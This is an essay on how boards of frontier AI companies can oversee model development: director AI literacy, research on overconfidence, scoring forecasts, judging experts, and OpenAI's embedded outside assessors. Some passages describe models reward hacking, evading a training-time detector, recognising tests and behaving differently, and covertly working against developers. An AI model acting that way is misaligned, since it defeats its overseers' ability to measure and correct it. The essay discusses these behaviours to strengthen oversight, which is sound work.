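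Cheemin Bo-Linn, a former IBM executive who chairs a board, takes a similar view in Corporate Board Member's *Duty Of Care Now Requires AI Literacy, Says Veteran Director Cheemin Bo-Linn*. She says directors needn't write code but can't meet their duty of care without a basic understanding of AI. She would not want a pure AI engineer or researcher on a board, and would look for someone who has run a technology business. Her legal claim is an opinion about where the law is heading. At a company that merely uses AI, a court might accept that directors relied on good advisers, but the New Jersey and Barings decisions already support her claim for a company whose whole business is AI.

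Gesser and colleagues make the most careful case against appointing AI specialists to boards. They argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the other qualities a public company needs in a director. Giving a seat to a specialist may leave the board short of expertise in another area, such as cybersecurity. Specialists often have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies. The other directors may also defer to the specialist too much or stop learning about AI themselves. Even so, the three lawyers would not discourage a company from appointing a good candidate if it finds one.

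They also make an exception for companies to which AI is so fundamental that the board requires an expert, though they write that the share of such companies is very small. OpenAI and Anthropic obviously belong to it, so the best-argued case against specialists supports having one on these companies' boards. The objection about conflicts of interest is stronger at a frontier AI company, since nearly everyone with recent experience of training large models has worked for the company or one of its rivals and may own shares in it. The objection that specialists are narrow is weaker, because their specialty is what the company sells.

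*The era of the generalist board director is over* (Kervin, 2026) reports on a Canadian governance summit at which three experienced speakers argued that boards can't treat AI as someone else's problem. The title goes further than their argument, because a director can take AI seriously and still be a generalist. The Centro judge made a point of praising boards whose members have varied backgrounds, as long as each member also pays attention to matters outside her own field.

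### Rules for users, and a gap for builders

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, in its original 2024 wording, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do what they can to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. This duty took effect in February 2025. In November of that year the European Commission proposed a weaker version, in which public authorities would encourage companies to train people, so the wording now in force may differ. Even the original would do little to ensure that a safety committee understands machine learning, because it does not mention directors and what counts as "sufficient" varies with people's experience and the setting in which they use the system.

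The Act covers companies that build AI as well as those that use it, but most writing on directors and AI covers only those that use it. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article on company law, explicitly deals with companies that adopt AI and not with the directors of leading developers. The guidance from NACD and Debevoise is also written for adopters. An adopter's board mostly needs to know whether a tool is worth buying and what might go wrong with it, whereas the developer's directors have to decide whether the tool should exist in that form. None of these proposals sets out what those directors would need to learn.

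This reference compiled the following table from the five lines of the example briefing, and no court or regulator has endorsed it. The second column lists basic concepts, comparable to the 12-month rule in the Centro case, that a director must know to see that a question needs asking. The last column lists details comparable to the accounting standards that judges have let directors leave to others.

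| Notion | What a director should be able to explain | What to ask | What specialists can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss doesn't show which abilities the model gained or how it will behave. | Which abilities did you predict before the run, and where were you wrong? | Selecting the data, finding faults during the run, and checking that both losses come from the same held-out text |
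| Post-training | Training strengthens whatever scores well, including cheating. A model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. | What is the hacking rate when you measure it by a method that training never used? | Designing rewards and hidden tests, and keeping graders away from the chain of thought |
| Scaling | The formulas forecast loss, and abilities can change by much more or much less. "Compute" may refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or answering. | Which compute would increase tenfold, and what result on which test would make you stop calling it incremental? | Fitting the curves, and judging how far beyond the largest test run they hold |
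| Generalization | A test result covers cases like those tested. A model's skill may carry over to a new setting when its restraint does not. | How will real use differ from the tests, and how does the model behave where it differs? | Building new tests, searching the training data for leaked questions, and looking for signs that the model recognizes a test |
| Capability jumps | Small gains at each step can add up to a large rise in finished tasks. A test with few attempts can't rule out a jump. | What completion rate did you expect before you ran this, and what rate would have made you tighten security? | Building the harness, choosing the token budget, and calculating the margins of error |

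## Whether conceptual fluency breeds false confidence

An outside director could learn to explain the five notions in that table within a few weeks, without ever training a model. She would then be in the position of the retired judge, who knew enough about reward hacking to ask a good question and then accepted a bad answer. Teaching directors some machine learning might even make them worse at their job. The argument for this has four steps:

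1. A short course raises people's sense of understanding more than it raises their understanding.
2. The extra confidence makes them ask fewer questions and defer less to people who know more.
3. Only research experience corrects the overconfidence, because researchers keep seeing their own expectations fail.
4. A fluent director therefore oversees a company worse than a director who knows that she is ignorant.

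### What a short course does to confidence

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers. After writing a detailed explanation of how a device worked, participants consistently rated their understanding lower, which suggests that they noticed the gaps only when they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) adds that explaining one thing can expose the illusion about something unrelated.

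*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their grasp of explanations. A director will therefore probably know whether she remembers a benchmark score, but she is more likely to be wrong about whether she understands why training against a detector can hide cheating. All five lines of the example briefing depend on explanations of that sort.

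Rozenblit and Keil didn't teach their participants anything, so their experiment can't show whether teaching makes the illusion worse. Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning studied beginners as they learned. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants did tasks such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), a repost of an essay Dunning co-wrote, explains that the symptoms were helpful but imperfect guides, so participants had no grounds for certainty. After each case, they learned whether they were right.

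Duke, in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, reports that participants were right 55% of the time at the start but thought they were right 50% of the time. After a few cases, their confidence quickly overtook their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning traced this "beginner's bubble" to theories that participants had formed too eagerly from a handful of patients. Later cases contradicted the theories, and confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy improved, but then confidence began to rise again. The other two studies looked at financial literacy. Young adults' ratings of their own literacy surged, while tests showed their actual knowledge growing slowly.

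In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Stav Atir and Dunning asked students at the start and end of a semester how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of them made up. *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that students in an introductory finance course claimed 56% more knowledge of the made-up finance terms by the end of the semester, compared with 8% more among students in a course on another subject.

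A psychology and law course had the same effect, and some of it remained two years later. Dunning (2026), in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, said that 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of concepts he and his colleague had invented.

Students who choose finance may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also ran two online experiments that randomly assigned people to a brief lesson on GPS or on another topic. The GPS lesson made people claim more knowledge of made-up GPS terms. It also made them more confident about real GPS terms the lesson hadn't mentioned, even after the researchers adjusted for test scores.

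Atir and Dunning give two reasons why finance students claim to know made-up terms. The students begin to see themselves as knowledgeable about finance, and they have learned just enough to guess a plausible meaning for any term that sounds right. A director who knows what reward hacking is could likewise claim to know "reward sediment", a meaningless term, because she assumes it refers to bad habits left over from earlier training.

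A plausible but wrong idea can make people less accurate than random guessing. Dunning has also asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the sun. They were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% chose winter, the correct answer, when random guessing would have given 25%. Most people chose summer, because they know that being closer to a heat source makes things hotter. A plausible explanation misled the retired judge about reward hacking in the same way.

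### Is the Dunning-Kruger effect a statistical accident?

Critics often dismiss findings like these because of a dispute over Dunning's most famous work. In 1999 he and Justin Kruger gave people tests, such as judging how funny jokes were, and asked them how well they had done compared with others. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* summarises the result. People in the bottom quarter grossly overestimated themselves, and people in the top quarter underestimated themselves by less. (The curve that usually illustrates the effect online, which plots confidence against competence, does not come from their data.)

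The objection is that much of this pattern would appear even if bad performers had no special lack of insight. Suppose 100 people take a test and every one of them guesses that they beat 65% of the others. The bottom quarter beat about 12% on average, so they seem to overestimate themselves by 53 percentage points. The top quarter beat about 88% and seem to underestimate themselves by 23. A chart of these results would look like the one from 1999, even though everyone made the same guess.

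Luck adds to the effect. Someone who usually does well may have a bad day and land in the bottom quarter. Her guess at her score reflects her usual performance, so it looks inflated, but on another day her score would be closer to it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Dunning replies that critics tend not to know the established methods of correcting for the problem, and that other researchers have examined the effect with those methods in mind. Such corrections do exist, but researchers still disagree about how much of the pattern remains after applying them.

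The dispute matters less here because it concerns what happens when researchers sort people by their scores. Atir and Dunning instead compared how two classes changed over a semester, so bad luck on a test would affect both classes alike. Luck also cannot explain why someone claims to know a term that doesn't exist.

The size of the effect is less certain. A 56% rise from a low starting point may still leave a low figure, and "some knowledge" can mean very little. The students had also learned some real finance. At least one introductory course seems to have had the opposite effect. When researchers surveyed a large group of students twice in a semester of introductory political science, confidence and knowledge moved closer together. A short course will therefore probably leave many directors feeling that they know more than they do, but this doesn't happen in every course.

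### Whether confident people ask less

If confidence makes people ask fewer questions and defer less, a board should judge those two effects differently. It is bad if a director asks fewer questions because she thinks she understands. But an outside director who defers less to the company's own staff may be doing her job, and this does harm only when the person she ignores is right.

Dunning suggested in the INFORMS release that people who think they have mastered a topic may be less likely to seek help or defer to experts. The course experiments did not test this. He has some evidence from a different study, in which business students took a test of emotional intelligence, learned their results, and were offered a self-improvement book at half price. Of the top quarter, 64% wanted the book, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter. Because the students knew their results, ignorance of their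 own weakness can't fully explain the difference. Dunning attributes it to ego, which suggests that telling a director about her blind spots won't always make her ask for help.

Surveys about science offer a larger but less direct test. *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá, 2019) uses 84,469 interviews conducted in 34 countries between 1989 and 2005. Each person heard up to 13 statements about science and could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". The researchers treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence, since the person could have answered "don't know". Both wrong answers and negative attitudes to science were most common among people with intermediate knowledge. The published version, *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence* (2023), reports the same pattern.

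Part of that peak may come from how the quiz is scored. Someone who knows no science and answers "don't know" to all 13 questions scores zero. Someone who knows equally little but guesses every time gets six or seven right by luck and the rest wrong, and so appears to have intermediate knowledge and a lot of confidence. A person with 12 right answers can have at most one wrong one. Francisco and colleagues acknowledge that the curve could reflect a mixture of people who guess and people who don't. They found it in each country separately, but every country could contain that mixture. A survey at a single point in time also can't show that learning made anyone overconfident.

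Even if conceptual fluency does breed false confidence, the effect could help or harm a board. Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* describes work by Nick Light that links overconfidence to rejecting the scientific consensus. An overconfident director might similarly overrule a sound safety assessment because she once read something that contradicted it. But staff have an interest in the release they are defending, and their presentations to the board don't have a scientific consensus behind them, so overconfidence could also lead her to challenge claims that deserve it.

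*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is closer to a board's situation because it describes an experiment in which people could use advice, in this case from an AI system. The researchers predicted that people who overestimated their own performance on a task would rely on the advice less, even where the system did better than they did. According to the paper's full title, an illusion of competence can hinder people from relying on AI appropriately. An overconfident director might likewise give too little weight to an independent evaluator's advice to a committee.

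Researchers have recently found a similar problem with AI literacy. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a study cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), 246 people used an AI model to help them answer 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with more AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

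This finding is easy to overstate because the participants were judging their answers to logic problems, not their understanding of AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) also point out, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, that existing measures of literacy tend to record how competent people believe they are. Someone who generally overrates herself would score high on such a measure and overrate her test results too, even if no course had made her more confident.

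### What ignorance does instead

The argument also assumes that a director who knows little will be cautious, which research by Tully and colleagues gives reason to doubt. They tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and asked how willing they were to use it. In most of their seven studies, people who knew less were more willing.

In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test of AI literacy, then rated how much of four writing assignments they would let a chatbot do, from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Each extra right answer went with an average rating about 0.05 lower, so a student with 21 right answers would rate her willingness only about 0.4 points below one with 13. Judging by the published statistics, literacy explained about 5% of the variation between students. In the three other studies of individuals that used a single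 overall measure of willingness, it explained between about 0.5% and 10%.

Tully and colleagues think awe explains why people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. People who don't know how a model produces a poem or a joke are more likely to see something magical in it. For tasks that people don't associate with distinctly human qualities, such as calculation, those who knew more were keener to use AI. A director of a frontier AI company mostly sees demonstrations in which a model argues, plans or writes like a person. If she has no idea how it does that, the demonstration may impress her more than it should.

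In Tully and colleagues' research, people who knew less about AI were more afraid of its effect on humanity and thought it less capable, yet they wanted to use it more. Being willing to use a chatbot is different from being willing to release one, so their fear might matter more on a safety committee than their enthusiasm. If so, a course could calm a director who had good reason to worry. The results suggest that knowing little about AI produces a mixture of awe and fear, and neither makes a person read a briefing carefully.

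They also asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose customers who knew more about AI, which the seven studies suggest was usually wrong. The executives were experienced business people answering a question about their own customers, so people relying on general business judgment can be as confidently wrong as people who have taken a short course.

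### Does research experience cure it?

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, distinguished how much people knew about a subject from how expert they felt. True experts were less likely to claim familiarity with things that don't exist, while people who saw themselves as experts were more likely to. Knowledge reduced these false claims more when people also thought highly of their expertise. That is reassuring for a safety committee, because a researcher on it will usually be an expert and feel like one.

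Yuhan Han and Dunning quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded how sure people were of each answer. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* reports that the experts were less overconfident on average, but that their higher scores could explain this.

Suppose an expert gets 90 of 100 questions right and a novice gets 60, and both say they are 90% sure of every answer. The expert is perfectly calibrated on average, and the novice is overconfident by 30 points, but neither can tell which of her answers are wrong. A committee that hears ten claims from the expert will probably hear at least one false claim, and she will state it as confidently as the rest.

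Philosophers and psychologists have argued that scientists share the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate one's own understanding. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect. He thinks science works because scientists learn to use one another's understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists' feeling of having understood something does not always match whether they have. Collins experienced this mismatch with underground detectors.

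Long practice with exact feedback doesn't necessarily cure overconfidence either. Chess players get unusually clear information about how good they are, because their ratings rise and fall with their results. Yet Dunning describes a 2025 study in which players believed their ratings understated their true ability, by up to 180 points on average. Under the usual rating formula, a player who overrates himself by 180 points would expect to score about 74% against his equals.

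Software developers can misjudge their own work just as badly. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. In 2026 METR said that newer tools probably did speed developers up, though it had trouble measuring by how much because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Even if AI tools may now save time, the programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong about work they had just done.

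AI researchers also misjudge their own field. The 2020 scaling formula misled developers about data, and Anthropic's acceleration surprised METR, even though the researchers involved had often seen their expectations fail.

Things other than research can also limit overconfidence. In Sanchez and Dunning's experiments, the beginner's bubble stopped growing when later cases contradicted people's theories, even though none of those people had done research on zombie diseases. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* compared two sections of students. In one, the teacher told 290 students that people tend to overestimate themselves and gave them practice at recalling material. They did better on the first exam and judged their own performance more accurately than the 251 students in the other section. Different teachers taught the two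 sections, so the teaching method may not explain the whole difference.

Frequent feedback on whether one was right helps in these cases. A researcher gets it whenever a training run finishes, and a student gets it from a quiz. Outside directors get very little. A director who accepts line 4 of the briefing in March may not learn for a year whether the model behaved in deployment as it did in the tests, and if the company decides not to release the model, she may never find out. With so little feedback, a director can stay in what Sanchez and Dunning call the beginner's bubble for her whole term.

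Research experience probably helps, mainly because people who know more make fewer mistakes. But the argument that only research experience helps is wrong, because students improved without it, and researchers who had it still made confident errors.

### Judges with a little science

None of these studies tested directors of AI companies. The closest evidence about overseers comes from judges and bank directors. Judges are more like outside directors, because they decide whether to accept technical evidence from people who know more than they do and who often work for one side.

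In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to assess for themselves whether scientific evidence was reliable. The factors it suggested include whether the theory can be tested and potentially proved false (falsifiability), how often the method gives wrong answers (its error rate), and whether other scientists generally accept it. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about these factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rate. They gave more weight to general acceptance, which requires them to know only what other scientists think.

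The director's version of that question is "Is this standard in the industry?", and staff can usually say yes. *Francis*, Barings and Centro showed that courts expect directors to do more than ask this and accept the answer when they are able to understand the matter themselves.

Judges seem to have continued to struggle with error rates. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) reports that earlier research found judges had trouble understanding the error-rate factor and used it less often than others. A director also needs an error rate to read line 2 of the briefing, where she has to ask how often the detector misses a cheat.

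These surveys support the idea that overseers can be comfortable in a technical role they don't understand. But they don't show that a little training makes things worse, and a later survey of judges suggests the opposite. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, found that judges who reported more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and said they excluded a higher share of forensic evidence. On average, the judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people and lawyers did, and by less than some forensic practitioners did.

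The survey relied on judges' own accounts, and judges who already distrust forensic evidence may be the ones who seek training. Judges can also exclude more evidence without excluding the right evidence. Likewise, a director who learned to reject every benchmark result would look vigilant but be useless. Still, if training mainly produced complacency, we would expect trained judges to admit more evidence, and they reported excluding more. Some practitioners also estimated error rates less accurately than the judges did, so people who do the work don't always know best how often it fails.

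### Banks with experts on the board

Critics of trained directors might find their best evidence in bank boards. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied US banks around the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis, but performed much worse during it. In a 2010 version of the study, the effect on performance was stronger at larger banks.

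Minton and colleagues found that the results were not driven by powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve whatever they wanted. They think the experts supported more risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. If so, the directors may have understood the risks quite well. Shareholders keep the profits when a risky loan pays off, while much of the loss from a failed bank falls on lenders, insurers and taxpayers.

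Their explanation should worry an AI company's board more than overconfidence does. Knowledge can help a director see how to take profitable risks as well as avoid them, and if a model attacked outside systems, much of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the company. A machine-learning course does nothing about this conflict of interest, though it is partly addressed by the legal duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects.

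*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) puts more weight on overconfidence. It covers 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk without performing better. The researchers suggest that overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards were responsible. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no outside investors pressing for a higher share price, so the shareholder explanation fits them less well.

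But both are correlations. A bank that already planned to take more risk may have recruited directors who understood complicated products. Financial experts on bank boards have also usually worked in finance, so they resemble the engineer on the committee more than the judge who took a course. If the bank studies show anything about confidence, they cast doubt on the idea that experience corrects false confidence.

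### Worse than which ignorant director?

The argument concludes by comparing a fluent director with one who knows she is ignorant, and the result depends on what the ignorant director does next. Suppose a year's briefings contain 100 claims, 20 of which do not follow from the evidence, and an independent specialist would catch 16 of those 20. The numbers here and below are invented.

| Director | What she does | Unsupported claims caught |
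|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, trusts the staff | Accepts all 100 claims | 0 of 20 |
| Fluent, trusts her own judgment | Challenges the claims that look wrong to her | 8 of 20 |
| Ignorant, gets help | Has the specialist check all 100 claims | 16 of 20 |

The fluent director does worse than the ignorant one who gets help, because 12 unsupported claims seemed fine to her and she saw no reason to have anyone check them. Atir and Dunning's experiments make this kind of false confidence plausible. But the fluent director does better than the one who admits her ignorance and then trusts the staff.

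Some evidence suggests that knowledge especially helps people reject false claims, which is the part of a director's job that matters here. Dunning and his colleagues showed people science headlines, some true and some reversed so that they were false. People tended to believe what they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising the true headlines and better still at rejecting the false ones. The research was still under way when Dunning described it, and it concerned general scientific knowledge built up over years. A director with a few weeks of training can expect only part of that benefit.

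The specialist in the table also has limited time. A company that runs several evaluations a week can't send every result to an outsider, so someone has to choose which to check. A director who doesn't understand machine learning can only choose at random or ask the staff, who may have an interest in which results get checked. A director who is fluent in the concepts can choose better, as long as she sends some claims that look fine to her as well as those that don't.

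The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about a fluent director who stops asking for help, but it is not a reason to prefer one who never learned what to ask. Lillian Pritchard's clients lost their money even though she may well have known that she did not understand reinsurance.

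## Checking one's understanding and judging experts

A director who has taken a short course can't treat her feeling that she understands machine learning as evidence that she does, because the course may have increased her confidence more than her knowledge. She needs a test that someone else can mark. Two quick ones are explaining a mechanism to a specialist and writing down a forecast of a result before seeing it.

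### Explaining a mechanism aloud

The director picks a mechanism that an upcoming decision depends on and rates her understanding of it from 1 to 7. She then explains it step by step, without notes, to a specialist who does not help. The specialist writes down each step she skips or gets wrong, and asks one question whose answer she has to work out herself. Afterward, she rates her understanding again.

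Suppose the retired judge tries this with line 2 of the example briefing and gives himself a 6 for understanding why reward hacking fell. He explains that a detector reads the model's attempts at a task and training penalises the cheats, so the model learns not to cheat. The specialist asks what happens when the detector misses a cheat. The judge says the cheat must keep its full reward, so the model may only be learning to evade the detector. He lowers his rating to 3, although he now understands the mechanism better than he did when he gave himself a 6.

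The second rating means little without the specialist's notes, since a person can be confidently wrong both times. The specialist should also come from outside the team seeking the decision, because staff who hope for a release may accept a weak explanation if it reaches the conclusion they want.

Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth are good evidence that explaining something lowers people's inflated ratings of their own understanding. Explaining also seems to help people learn. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994), schoolchildren who explained a text about the circulatory system to themselves as they read learned more than children who read it twice.

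It is less certain that explaining leads to better decisions. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to explain how policies such as a carbon trading scheme would work. Their opinions became more moderate, but Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found no such change in three replications. A director should expect the exercise to show her where her understanding stops, but it is up to her whether she then votes differently.

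### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts test judgement more directly, because the result doesn't depend on a specialist's opinion of the answer. The usual way to mark them comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. (Some forecasting tournaments use a version that doubles every score.)

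Suppose the committee's secretary sends the directors a description of the network-attack exercise in line 5 before the staff reveal the result. The description includes the number of attempts and the old model's record of 0 in 10, and the secretary asks for the probability that the new model will finish at least once. One director writes 20% and another writes 50%. The new model finishes three times, so the first director's penalty is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and the second's is (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. If the model had failed every time, the first director's penalty would have been only 0.04, and the second's would still have been 0.25.

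Under the formula, the director's average penalty is lowest when she states the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 20%, her average penalty is 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% to look decisive, and 0.25 for saying 50% to look cautious.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, penalizes overconfidence heavily. A director who says she is 90% sure of each of ten claims, and is right about seven, averages 0.25. She could have got the same score without knowing anything by answering 50% every time. If she had said 70% each time, she would have averaged 0.21.

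A year of board meetings may produce only about 20 forecasts, which is too few to rank directors. Luck alone would typically move the average score of the director in the last example by about 0.08, twice the difference between her 0.25 and the 0.21 she could have had. The scores become useful over several years, or as a record of individual surprises. A single score of 0.64 is a good reason to find out which belief was wrong.

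The main evidence that people can improve at this comes from forecasting tournaments on world politics sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over a control group across four years, and that practice separately improved accuracy too. Both groups made scored forecasts, so the comparison shows the value of the training more clearly than that of the scoring. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with directors and machine-learning results.

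The most useful questions are those where a plausible theory might give the wrong answer. A director who remembers that models may recognise a test would probably expect those that do to behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being tested or graded ("metagaming"). These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI too. If the director had put 80% on the opposite result, she would have received a squared-error penalty of 0.64 and learned that recognising a test can push behaviour in either direction. The tests still had some value, since models that did better on them also tended to do better in real use.

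### What a course from 2024 is worth now

A director who took an excellent course in the summer of 2024 and passed both checks then would still be right about what loss measures, why a detector becomes unreliable once it is used in training, and why ten attempts are weak evidence. But she would probably have learned that companies improve models mainly by enlarging pretraining, since the first reasoning models appeared only that September. She would also have learned to watch SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since dropped.

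Her idea of outside testing would also be out of date. Evaluators used to test a model mostly at its final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The numbers a director learns go out of date fastest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A director still relying on the March figures in October would have underestimated the success rate on the shorter tasks by half. Test designs also go out of date. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation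 of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

She can therefore repeat the explanation check about once a year, or when the company changes its training method, but she should look up the current numbers before every vote. If she fails a check just before a vote, she should tell the committee. It can postpone the decision, attach conditions to it, or get someone to examine the claim she couldn't follow. That person will know more than she does, so she needs a way to decide whether to believe him.

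### Goldman's novice

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice faced with two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. She can't settle the question herself because much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning that an outsider can't check whether it is true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she can still use: the two people's arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials).

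Suppose the head of alignment tells the committee that reward hacking has fallen to 2%, while an engineer on the monitoring team says the cheating has only become harder to detect. Both are employees who own shares in the company.

The directors can't check what the head of alignment or the engineer says about the detector, but they can notice if only one of them answers the other's objections. Goldman counted this as indirect evidence, but warned that quick, smooth replies may just reflect polish. The head of alignment briefs the board every quarter, while the engineer may never have done it before and may be contradicting the person who decides her promotion. A director who judges by how well each of them presents will tend to side with the more senior person.

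If eight more researchers support a claim made by the head of alignment, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently. Suppose a director starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. One endorsement raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. A second expert who reached the same view independently raises it to 88%. But if the other experts would have repeated whatever the first said, the probability stays at 73%, even if all eight endorse the claim. Researchers at the same company often read the same dashboard, with figures from the same detector, so their views may not be independent.

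Credentials are a little better, since universities award some of them. But the most relevant experience, training very large models, exists almost entirely inside a few companies, which also decide who gets the title "head of alignment". A doctorate shows that someone can do research, but it is little evidence that they checked a particular figure.

Looking at experts' interests and biases is useful in many disputes because outsiders can often spot a conflict of interest without technical knowledge. Here both speakers gain if the release goes well, so this test doesn't help the directors decide whom to believe and mostly gives them a reason to trust everyone less. It still helps when someone argues against her own interest. The engineer would lose money if the release slipped, which makes her warning more credible, although she might also want a bigger budget for her team.

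Goldman was most hopeful about judging experts by their track records. An outsider can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether the eclipse arrives on the predicted day. At a company, though, staff control which predictions anyone remembers, and they can leave failed forecasts out of later presentations. If the company shelves a model, nobody learns how it would have behaved.

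This is also the weakness a board can do most about. It can have staff submit forecasts before each evaluation, have the board's secretary keep them, and score them with the same formula as the directors' forecasts. After two years it would know whether the head of alignment or the engineer had been surprised more often. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the same standard suits a developer's staff.

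### Four assessors inside OpenAI

A board can also bring in outside experts. On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Embedded assessors work inside the company, on its systems.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
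|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
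| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | Its own report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training | "Deep access", without published details | Findings as the work proceeds, written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

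Transluce gives the clearest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

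Apollo can explain publicly how the limits affected its work. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

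Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible if a finding would help attackers. But the public may then read about a weakness after the company has repaired it, so the committee should ask to hear findings when the assessors make them.

Critics say this falls well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that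 embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

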